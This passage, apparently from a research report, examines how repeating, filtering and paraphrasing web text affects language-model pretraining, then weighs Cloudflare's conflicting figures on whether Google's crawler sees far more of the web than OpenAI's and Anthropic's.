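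They also found that larger models gained more from additional unique text. Chinchilla's formula rules this out, because it adds the text penalty and the size penalty separately, so that more text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. Their replacement combines the two:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

In this law, the effect of U depends on N. A small model cannot absorb everything in its text, so more text hardly helps it, while a large model runs out of things to learn. On the quarter of the results held back as a test, the law's typical error was about 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's form. If the pattern holds at full scale, a company with more unique text than its rivals would benefit more from that advantage as models grew, at least once all the companies were repeating their text.

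### Repeating one scarce source in a mixture

Developers can repeat some text more than the rest. They often have plenty of general web text but only a little of something they particularly want, such as mathematics or a less common language. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their main experiment mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English.

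The models could usefully read the scarce text 15 to 20 times, far more than the four-epoch rule suggests. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the steady supply of fresh English, which acts as a regulariser. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as much text in total, so at these shares both models read the German about 20 times.

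Larger models started to overfit after fewer repetitions, yet they reached a lower loss on German before overfitting. With two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, the best number of repetitions reached about 30 when the team made both especially small.

Sedova and colleagues apply the 2023 formula for effective data to the scarce text alone and add the fresh general text at full value to predict these results. The resulting law chooses mixtures better than the alternatives they tried, but in the median case a model trained on the best mixture could have reached the same loss as one trained on the law's choice with 26% fewer tokens. The 15 to 20 repetitions are best for predicting German, and a developer who cares equally about English might prefer fewer.

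Repeating even a small source often enough can harm a model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

Repetition creates a problem for developers who test mixtures on small models first. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small trial and the full run repeat a scarce source a different number of times, even when its share of the mixture is the same. Suppose a developer has 500 million tokens of mathematics and makes them 5% of the mixture. A trial on 10 billion tokens uses the mathematics once, but a full run on 10 trillion tokens uses it 1,000 times. The 5% share might work well in the trial and then cause the full run to overfit badly.

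### Extending the results to the largest models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most of it from models with fewer than 2 billion. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) is the most useful guide to extending it to larger models, because it separates the effect of a model's size from the effect of how much text the model has. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh and repeated text, and compared the losses directly to measure the value of a repeated token.

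A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. This bears on the claim about Google, because a rival with half as much usable text could read it twice and get nearly the same benefit, provided that the missing half contained the same kinds of material. Later epochs were worth less. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after a number of epochs given by:

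m ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The number of epochs the formula gives depends on training tokens per parameter and hardly at all on model size. It is about 5.5 at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 210, the median for dense models with 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Overtrained models should therefore tolerate more repetition than the four-epoch rule suggests.

The formula also suggests that the forecast for 2028 treats repeated text reasonably. If the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is 60 trillion unique tokens read five times, a model with a trillion parameters would train on 300 tokens per parameter. Its repeated tokens would keep at least half their value for up to about 11 epochs. This is only a rough check, because that model would be nearly 3,000 times larger than any used to fit the formula.

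Larger models tolerate less repetition if the amount of text stays fixed. Chai and Xiong found that on a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. This explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether repetition harms large models more. It also means a small experiment is a better guide to a large run when both have the same number of unique tokens per parameter.

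The size of the penalty carries over less well from one team's training runs to another's. Another of Chai and Xiong's formulas, which predicts how much loss repetition adds, implies a gap of more than 1% for the 8.7-billion-parameter model of 2023, but the measured gap was 0.5%. The simple penalty coefficient that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs was only an eighth of the one they found in their own. Switching to a more heavily filtered set of web pages changed the coefficient by just 5%, so the difference probably comes from how the teams trained their models. Chai and Xiong also found that repeating one portion of the text several times before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats out. A laboratory would therefore have to measure the penalty for its own training methods.

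The fivefold gain from regularisation and ensembling is the hardest result to extend to larger datasets. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and predict that the gain continues beyond that, but their method depends on models that are very large relative to their text. Their largest model had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, 60 trillion tokens would require a model with 420 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs, as they did, would take about 2,400 times the computation of the largest known training run. A developer with 100 million tokens of Basque could use the same methods today.

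## How pages become training data, and how models add to it

Developers turn web pages into training text by fetching the pages, extracting the text, removing duplicates, scoring quality and deciding how much of each kind of text to use. Most of these steps discard material, and one developer can end up with more than ten times as much text as another who started with the same pages. Developers can also have models rewrite pages or write new ones, so the supply of training text is less fixed than a count of the text on the web suggests.

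### Fetching and extraction

Suppose a home-repair blog has an 800-word post on bleeding a radiator. A crawler saves it as HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the organisation's crawler collected 2.20 billion pages in two weeks that month, including 767.9 million from addresses it had never visited. The archive takes up 382 tebibytes uncompressed, or about 190 kilobytes a page. About 5 kilobytes of the radiator post's file is useful text, and the rest is menus, adverts, links to other posts and layout code.

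Extraction software has to find the post among all this. *Pulpie* (Minhas and Nigam, 2026) found that 70% of the blocks on a typical page are boilerplate. Older extractors follow hand-written rules, such as dropping blocks that are mostly links, while some newer ones are small language models that label each block as content or boilerplate. Minhas and Nigam, who make one of these models, estimate that cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with theirs and $159,000 with Dripper, the leading alternative. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

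*Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the extractor leaves quite different pages in the training corpus, even when the filters are the same. Models trained on the output of different extractors can still score about the same on standard language tasks. The differences were larger for tables and code, which some extractors damage, with scores changing by up to 10 percentage points on a test about tables and 3 points on a programming test.

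Common Crawl also offers its pages as ready-made text, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, considers the extraction method less than ideal for pretraining. For its FineWeb dataset, Hugging Face extracted the text from the original HTML instead, which was one of the most expensive steps in the process. It thinks the ready-made text could still be a reasonable compromise for teams with small budgets.

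Hugging Face later thought it had effectively exhausted Common Crawl's HTML and could get more text only by running its own crawler or generating synthetic data. Then it turned to the PDFs in the same archive, which open-source developers had largely ignored. As Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* describes, these PDFs yielded more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. That is almost as much text as some strictly filtered web datasets contain. Common Crawl cuts off large files, so Hugging Face had to download some of the PDFs again.

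### Removing duplicates

Other sites may have copied the radiator post, perhaps with a new title and a few changed words. Without deduplication, a model would train on every copy in each epoch. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) names two common methods for finding duplicates: MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing for nearly identical pages, and suffix arrays for passages repeated in otherwise different pages.

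MinHash splits a page into short overlapping runs of words, converts each run into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share of all their distinct runs that appear in both. Repeating this with 100 different functions gives each page a signature of 100 numbers.

Comparing every pair of signatures among billions of pages would take far too long. Locality-sensitive hashing therefore splits each signature into groups, say 20 groups of five numbers, and compares only pages that agree on an entire group. If two pages share a fraction s of their runs, the probability that they agree on at least one group is:

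1 − (1 − s^5)^20

This is 99.96% for pages that share 80% of their runs and 0.6% for pages that share 20%, so the method finds nearly all close copies and skips nearly all unrelated pairs.

*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) gives figures for the open-source Marin project, which started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Many of these datasets overlap because they come from the same crawls. Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents (12%) and 2.13 trillion tokens (8%). A raw crawl could well contain a larger share of duplicates, because other organisations had already processed the datasets Marin used.

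Marin also deletes any document that shares an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark it uses to test its models, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. This removed another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the original total, and left 23.1 trillion.

### Scoring quality

Filtering usually removes the most text. Simple rules check a page's language, its length and how often its lines repeat. A typical rule requires a page to contain at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", so the radiator post would pass but a list of part numbers would fail. Stricter pipelines then use a classifier, a small model trained to recognise good pages.

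*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports how much of a Common Crawl sample various filters keep. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the tokens, a filter for repeated passages 45.3%, and the common-word rule 50.4%. All of RefinedWeb's rules together kept 13%. The pipeline for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, adds deduplication and a classifier, and kept 2.1%.

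The forecast that text will run out around 2028 therefore depends heavily on the choice of filter. The RefinedWeb rules would leave about 66 trillion of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, near the bottom of the range of 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens that the forecast implies. DCLM's filters would leave about 11 trillion. Both keep only English, so a developer who also uses other languages in training would have more.

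Rules also discard a lot of good text. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge 5,000 pages and compared its judgments with those of the usual rules. Depending on the rule, the model considered 31% to 65% of the rejected pages worth keeping. Most rules keep or drop whole pages, so the radiator post could be dropped because of a long, repetitive comment thread underneath it.

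### Setting the mixture

Developers then decide how often the model should see each kind of text. Marin sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets. It sets the quality thresholds separately for prose, code and mathematics, because good code looks different from good prose. The radiator post might go into a bucket of mid-quality household advice. Held argues that even lower-quality documents are useful, since much of what a model will encounter is messy.

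To choose the weights, Marin's team trained just over 1,000 small models, each on a different mixture of the buckets, and tested them on benchmarks. They then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the weights, which lets them compare mixtures they have never tried. Weights chosen from small runs may still repeat a scarce bucket too often in the full run.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training data for one large model. Its developers had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and trained the model on 23.8 trillion, counting repeats. They used English web pages 1.5 times on average, science and mathematics 2.1 times, and code 2.3 times, but they used only 71% of the available web text in other languages. Web pages in all languages made up 40% of the training tokens, and code made up 35%.

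Developers of smaller models can leave much of the text they collect unused. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a model for phones and other devices. Its developers gathered more than 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources, more than they planned to train on, but they still repeated some sources while using only part of others.

### Having a model clean the pages

Developers relied on rules because running a language model over every page used to cost too much. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model that follows a written description of useful training data. The model reads a page's raw HTML and either turns it into training text or discards the page.

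From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as the pipeline behind NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the resulting text. On two sets of evaluations, they had up to 12.9% lower prediction error, measured in bits per byte, than models trained on the other two datasets.

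The comparison with Nemotron-CC better shows the gain in quantity, since DCLM discards most pages on purpose. But even a 30% increase from the same pages is useful, and it required no extra crawling.

To process the whole web, Liang trained three small, fast models to imitate the large one, the biggest with 68 million parameters. Their decisions about which pages to keep matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. Text processed by the small models worked even better than text processed by the large one, lowering the best error by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger test models. Liang used the small models to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times the size of DCLM-Baseline.

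Yu and colleagues made a related system that can repair pages as well as select them. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model first extracts a page's main text. It then leaves the text unchanged, cuts noisy lines, rewrites the text if it is informative but badly written, or deletes the page. Most of these operations need only a short list of lines to remove, which limits the computation required. On the radiator post, the model could cut the comment thread and keep the instructions.

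### Strict filters or more epochs

A stricter filter leaves less text, so a training run of a given length has to repeat it more. Yu and colleagues compared cleaning methods by applying each to the same 17.7 billion tokens, then training models of three sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb are sets of rules from well-known public datasets.

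| Cleaning method | Unique tokens | Score, 0.4 billion parameters | Score, 1.4 billion | Score, 2.8 billion | Readings by the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 billion | 0.133 | 0.225 | 0.280 | 3.2 |
| C4 rules | 5.1 billion | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.241 | 11.0 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 billion | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.279 | 10.8 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 billion | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.301 | 7.9 |
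| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 0.153 | 0.273 | 0.318 | 7.5 |

For the smallest model, which trained on most of the filtered sets for less than two passes, the C4 and FineWeb rules were better than no filter. For the largest, the FineWeb rules were no better than no filter, and the C4 rules were much worse. RefinedWeb's rules and ReScraper, which kept more text, still had a clear advantage.

Mohri and colleagues tested the effect of filtering when much more computation is available. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of various sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version for many epochs, tuned weight decay to limit overfitting, and measured the loss on three sets of cleaner text. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the raw text than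 when trained on four of the five filtered versions. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than training on any of the filtered versions. The lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the raw text.

Their explanation is that a large model has enough parameters to store junk separately from useful patterns, while in a small model the two interfere. To test this, they added Common Crawl pages with the words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the real text eight to one, where its loss was still falling. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words are related.

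This does not mean developers should stop filtering now. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text overtook one trained on the RefinedWeb version after about one epoch when the sample had 670 million tokens, but only after about ten when it had 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Extrapolating from these runs, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a 240-trillion-token pool of raw Common Crawl text would overtake its RefinedWeb version at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times the largest known training run and ten times the level projected for 2030 in a forecast they cite. The extrapolation is very long, since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample.

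*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that sparse models overfit more to repeated text than dense models do. It also reports that training once on all the unfiltered text worked better than training repeatedly on strictly filtered text. The researchers think a moderate filter with some repetition would probably work better than either.

The Loopie developers filtered their data strictly. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) explains that they trained for four epochs on about 570 billion high-quality tokens because they had earlier found that this could work better than training once on a larger, lower-quality corpus. That is consistent with the other results. Their first training stage was only 2.28 trillion tokens long, so they could be selective without repeating text very often. A developer training on 30 trillion tokens would have to go through the same corpus more than 50 times.

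### Text written by models

Paraphrasing changes a page more than cleaning does. A model rewrites the page in another form, so the radiator post might become a list of questions and answers, starting with why a radiator is cold at the top. Models can also generate text without a source page, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic. In distillation, a new model is trained to imitate another model, often using text that the other model generated.

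Large training runs already use a lot of this text. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* gives the dataset's size as 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Su (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from this dataset. It scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, but only half a point higher on average over ten tasks. These results don't show how much of the gain came from synthetic text and how much from better filtering.

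The clearest disclosure comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The developers took web text from two later versions of Nemotron-CC and discarded everything below medium-high quality. About three quarters of the tokens they kept were synthetic, consisting of paraphrases, translations into English, and questions and answers based on web documents. The "web text" in a large model's training corpus can therefore be mostly text generated by another model. Translation could also ease the shortage of Chinese text, at least on subjects covered in other languages.

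Developers disagree about how much synthetic text to use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus of natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic text, while Microsoft AI left synthetic text out of its 30 trillion pretraining tokens.

### How much a derived token is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared paraphrasing training text with repeating it. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion tokens of repeats or paraphrases. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in styles such as questions, tables and FAQs.

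Their compute-data scaling law adds derived tokens to Chinchilla's formula at a discount:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

Here D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. The factor η is the value of a derived token, from 0 for worthless to 1 for as good as fresh text. It depends on r, the number of derived tokens per fresh token:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Muennighoff and colleagues' law for repeated text has the same form, in which derived tokens can never add more than R* times the original text. They treated R* as a constant, but Qin and colleagues found that it shrinks as models grow and as the amount of fresh text per parameter increases:

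R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The table shows R*, calculated from their fitted constants, for models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last row extrapolates well beyond the models they trained.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.6 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 94 million | 1.9 billion | 8.5 | 8 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4 | 0.7 |
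| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing is much better than repeating text for the smallest model and much worse for the larger ones. For example, if the 600-million-parameter model has 12 billion fresh tokens and its developer adds 36 billion derived tokens, each derived token is worth 0.70 of a fresh token if it is a repeat and 0.24 if it is a paraphrase.

Paraphrasing may still be useful for large models. The paraphraser was small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and its mistakes may matter more to a model that could have learned more from the original. The source corpus was also carefully prepared, so paraphrasing had little to clean up. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models trained on a mixture with about 30% paraphrased text reached the same performance five to ten times faster.

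The law is also imprecise. When Qin and colleagues fitted it to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the losses of larger ones, the typical error was about 8%, more than three times Chinchilla's predicted lead over Gopher.

One of its predictions conflicts with Chai and Xiong's results. They found that repeated tokens stay useful for longer when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found the reverse. Chai and Xiong's method seems more reliable here because it directly compares runs on fresh and repeated text. In the compute-data law, η includes any error in the fitted curve for fresh text, a limitation Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

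Repeating or paraphrasing text adds few facts that the original lacks. Distillation from a stronger model can add many, because that model may have learned from text the developer doesn't have. This can help a laboratory catch up, but a laboratory with the best model has no better one to learn from. It might still gain something from a teacher of equal size, as the student models in Kim and colleagues' experiments did.

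### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on other models' output will degrade. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models got worse over several generations when each trained on text generated by the previous one. They called this model collapse. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly narrow and distorted text.

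This can happen even if each model is nearly perfect. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a million, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If it writes a million passages, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model, trained only on those passages, can't learn the fact, and neither can a later model trained only on its output.

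Keeping the original text in the mixture prevents this kind of loss, because every generation of model still trains on the passage that contains the fact. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much milder. Developers generally keep real text. Qin and colleagues mixed their paraphrases with the original documents, and 4.4 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens are not synthetic. Paraphrases also start from real pages, which limits how far they can drift from real text.

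Another reply is that people and programs select synthetic text before models train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) points out that people mostly publish the model outputs they like. It analyses mathematically how training repeatedly on such output affects models, and relates the result to the preferences behind the selection. The researchers also warn that selecting by a classifier's confidence can introduce biases, a concern for any pipeline that scores pages with a classifier.

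Selection can itself cause collapse if it always favours the same qualities. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that selecting with several reward functions can avoid this because, under certain conditions, the model settles into a stable state that preserves variety. These results apply to idealised models, and keeping a variety of popular outputs does not guarantee that a rare fact survives.

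Developers can check the text they generate for lost variety. The K2-Horizon team compresses many synthetic documents together and compares the result with natural web pages and code, because documents that repeat each other's wording compress more. AI-written pages from the open web are harder to manage because crawls collect them without labels. Mohri and colleagues argue for using unfiltered text, but they base this on pages from before 2023, when few were AI-written, and they say it is unclear whether more AI-written pages would do harm.

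## How much of the web each company's crawler sees

The argument that Google has a training advantage starts with how many pages each company can fetch, before any cleaning or filtering. Most of the public evidence comes from Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, so it can record which crawlers fetch which pages. Its figures show Googlebot fetching more pages than OpenAI's GPTBot, but the lead shrank by almost half from one two-month sample to the next.

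### The size of Google's index

A search engine finds the addresses of many more pages than it crawls, because links reveal pages that the crawler never visits. It then indexes only some of the pages it crawls. A company can make its coverage look larger by quoting the number of addresses found or pages crawled instead of the number indexed.

Search companies used to advertise the size of their indexes, as AltaVista, a leading search engine, did in the late 1990s. In June 2000 Google claimed the largest index, with more than a billion addresses, but it had indexed the full text of only about 560 million of them and knew the others just from links. In August 2005 Yahoo announced an index of more than 19 billion documents, when Google's home page gave a figure of about 8 billion. A month later Google removed the number from its home page and said its index was three times as large as any competitor's.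 If both companies counted the same way, Google's index would have had to grow about sevenfold in a few weeks, so they were probably counting differently. In 2008 Google said it had found a trillion distinct addresses but did not index them all.

The best figure for Google's index since then comes from the American antitrust case over its search business. The index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, according to testimony quoted in Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google's Search Index Size?* Under cross-examination, Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, said the index had been smaller than that "for a time", and he did not know of any specific change in its size over the following three years. The figure is old, and "documents" includes PDFs, patents and books as well as ordinary web pages.

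Nayak's figure is well above the 250 billion pages assumed in the forecast for 2028, but if the extra documents had the same average length, they would delay the forecast date by only about six months.

Nayak also explained why Google leaves most of the web out of its index. Google comes across trillions of pages, many of them spam. Pages have become larger, and Google stores more information about each one, so the same storage holds fewer documents. According to Nayak, Google stops adding data at about the point where the falling value of more data no longer justifies the cost of processing it. Google is judging that value for search, and a page that no one will ever look for could still be useful for training. Google could in principle train on pages it had crawled but not indexed, so even an exact index size would not reveal the size of its training corpus.

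### Matthew Prince's claim

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and by one analyst's account it beat every other model on 19 of 20 benchmarks. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave Cuthbertson his explanation in *How Google leapfrogged ChatGPT*: "It's because Google has access to more data". He dismissed the idea that Google had better chips or researchers. In this account, websites have to let Googlebot in because they depend on visitors from Google's search results, and Google uses the same crawler to collect material for AI.

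According to the interview, Google's crawlers see 322% more of the web than OpenAI's and 484% more than Anthropic's. These percentages appear to be ratios misprinted as increases. Seeing 322% more pages would mean seeing 4.2 times as many, but in Cloudflare's data Google's crawlers see 3.2 times as many pages as OpenAI's and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic's.

For its review of 2025, Cloudflare sampled successful requests for web pages in October and November and measured what share of the different pages each crawler had fetched. Googlebot reached 11.6% of them and GPTBot 3.6%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. The ratio between them is Prince's 3.2.

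Prince repeated the claim on X on 30 January 2026, in a post quoted by PPC Land (2026). This time he gave the figure of 4.8 for Microsoft, whose ratio in the published sample is about 4.5. He also wrote that Google saw more than six times as much of the web as "nearly everyone else", but the sample ratios for Anthropic and Meta are both about 4.8.

### Cloudflare's second sample

On the same day, Cloudflare published much lower ratios on its blog. *Google's AI advantage*, by Palmieri and Hufnagel, reported that Googlebot had fetched roughly 8% of the addresses in a two-month sample, 1.76 times as many as GPTBot and 1.70 times as many as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. In a later filing to the UK's competition regulator, Cloudflare (2026) dates this sample to December 2025 and January 2026, immediately after the first sample.

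The table compares the two samples. The shares for the other crawlers in the second sample come from dividing Googlebot's 8% by the published ratios, so they are approximate.

| Crawler | Share of pages, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's multiple | Share of pages, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Googlebot's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 11.6% | 1 | 8% | 1 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 3.2 | 4.5% | 1.76 |
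| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 2.4% | 4.8 | 4.7% | 1.70 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.4% | 4.8 | 2.7% | 2.99 |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 2.6% | 4.5 | 2.5% | 3.26 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.06% | 193 | 0.05% | 167 |

Neither the blog post nor the filing mentions the earlier figures or explains the change. Googlebot's share fell by about a third, GPTBot's rose by a quarter and ClaudeBot's nearly doubled. These changes can't be explained just by the second sample including more pages that none of these crawlers had visited, because that would have lowered every crawler's share in the same proportion. Either the crawlers behaved differently or Cloudflare changed its method of counting in a way that affected some crawlers more than others.

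A change in behaviour is quite plausible, because crawling varies a lot from month to month. In its annual review, Cloudflare (2025) describes GPTBot's activity as volatile, with a peak in June. ClaudeBot's crawling roughly doubled in the first half of the year, then fell most of the way back. Googlebot's share of all requests for web pages rose from just under 2.5% in January to 11% in late April, and ended the year at 5%. A ratio from any two months therefore depends partly on which companies were crawling heavily at the time.

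Counts of requests go back further than counts of unique pages. Between July 2024 and July 2025, Googlebot's share of all requests from AI and search crawlers rose from 37.5% to 39%, and GPTBot's rose from 4.7% to 11.7%, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). Googlebot therefore went from making 8 times as many requests as GPTBot to making 3.3 times as many in the period before Gemini 3 came out.

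The timing fits poorly with Prince's explanation. Google had privileged access long before ChatGPT, and by this measure its lead in access was shrinking when its models caught up. Pages collected earlier could still have helped, so the timing does not refute the claim. But an advantage Google had all along cannot by itself explain why it went from behind to ahead in 2025.

### What the samples miss

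The most important omission is everything a company fetched before the two months began. A search engine has to keep returning to pages to keep its results current, but a developer needs to fetch a page only once to train on it. If GPTBot collected an article in June and did not come back, the October sample leaves the article out of OpenAI's total even though OpenAI has the text.

Suppose that every two months Googlebot fetched a random 11.6% of a fixed set of pages and GPTBot fetched a random 3.6%. After a year, Googlebot would have fetched 52% of the pages at least once and GPTBot 20%, a ratio of 2.7. After three years, the figures would be 89% and 48%, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio would keep falling because Googlebot would have fewer new pages left to fetch.

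Real crawlers don't choose pages at random. PPC Land reports that more than half of the crawling by bots that Cloudflare considers legitimate goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. If each crawler kept returning to the same pages, the original ratio would hardly change. New pages appear all the time, and a crawler with wider reach will find more of them. Google has been crawling since the 1990s, so it may also have copies of pages that disappeared before OpenAI existed.

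Comparing Googlebot with GPTBot also leaves out OpenAI's other crawlers. GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and ChatGPT-User opens pages to answer users' questions. Googlebot collects pages for both search and training. The omission was small in July 2025, when OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User each made 0.9% of requests, but OAI-SearchBot's traffic grew quickly that autumn. GPTBot may be the right crawler to count for training, but Googlebot's total is then too high because it includes pages fetched only for search and pages whose owners have opted out of Gemini training.

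A developer can also get text without crawling. OpenAI has signed content deals with publishers, and any text they deliver directly would not show up as page requests on Cloudflare's network. Scanned books or a copy of Common Crawl's archive would not show up there either.

#### Sites outside Cloudflare

Cloudflare handles traffic for somewhat more than 20% of the web. There is good reason to doubt that this sample is representative of AI crawlers' access, as Prince claims. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would start blocking AI crawlers by default unless they paid. Its counts include only successful requests, so each blocked visit from another crawler widens Googlebot's measured lead. Palmieri and Hufnagel report that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites used Cloudflare's blocking tool against crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as against Googlebot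 and Bingbot.

The figures for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, suggest that this effect could be large. In the second sample, Googlebot fetched 714 times as many pages as CCBot. CCBot fetched 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl. If it had fetched only that many during Cloudflare's two months, and the ratio held across the whole web, Googlebot would have fetched about 1.6 trillion different pages, four times the number of documents in Google's index in 2020. The more likely explanation for this gap is that CCBot has much less access to the sites of Cloudflare's customers than to other sites, though it is also possible that Googlebot fetches far more pages than Google indexes.

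By Cloudflare's count CCBot barely registers, yet its archive is the source of most of the open datasets that developers train on.

Blocking still puts Google's competitors at a disadvantage, and it happens outside Cloudflare too. Many websites have a robots.txt file that asks particular crawlers to stay away. Cloudflare looked at these files on nearly 3,900 of the 10,000 most popular domains and found that sites most often asked GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot to stay away completely. Very few sites asked this of Googlebot. Google therefore has better access, but measurements on Cloudflare's network are a poor guide to how much better, because the network blocks Google's competitors by default.

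#### Duplicate pages

Cloudflare counts different addresses, and several addresses can hold the same text. An online shop, for example, may show the same list of kettles at one address sorted by price and at another sorted by rating. It seems likely that Googlebot's additional pages include more of these duplicates than GPTBot's pages do, because Googlebot covers sites so thoroughly. If so, its lead in distinct text is smaller than its lead in addresses. Cloudflare has not published the figures needed to calculate how much smaller.

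#### Cloudflare's interest

Cloudflare makes money from the problem Prince describes. It sells tools for controlling AI crawlers, and in July 2025 it launched a service that lets websites charge them for each page. Google has little reason to pay, because websites already let Googlebot crawl them for free. Cloudflare wants the UK regulator to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, which would let websites block or charge the AI crawler without disappearing from search results. A large measured lead for Googlebot helps its case.

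The counts may still be right, since Cloudflare published the lower ratios in documents that argue for splitting up Googlebot, where higher ratios would have been more persuasive. But Prince continued to quote the higher ratio on the day the lower one came out, so anyone using these figures should give both.

### OpenAI's own search index

Cloudflare's samples predate most of the public evidence about OpenAI's search index, which now answers a large share of ChatGPT's searches. According to The Information, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified that the company sought access to Google's search data in July 2024 while building its own search product. By then OpenAI was already working on an index and had set a target of answering 80% of queries from it. Testimony summarised by Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, expressed much less confidence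 about reaching 100%. Even with full access to Google's data, OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether that was possible.

Between 21 May and 21 July 2026, the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers included a label showing where each search result came from, according to Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index* (2026). Three of the four labels referred to outside services that scrape results from search engines, and the fourth, "Labrador", referred to OpenAI's own index.

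Search Engine Land reports several tests of whether Labrador was Microsoft's Bing under another name. Only 1.5% of the addresses Labrador returned were among Bing's top 20 results for the same searches. None of its text excerpts matched Bing's, and 24% of its page titles exceeded Bing's 75-character limit. These differences suggest that Bing did not supply the results.

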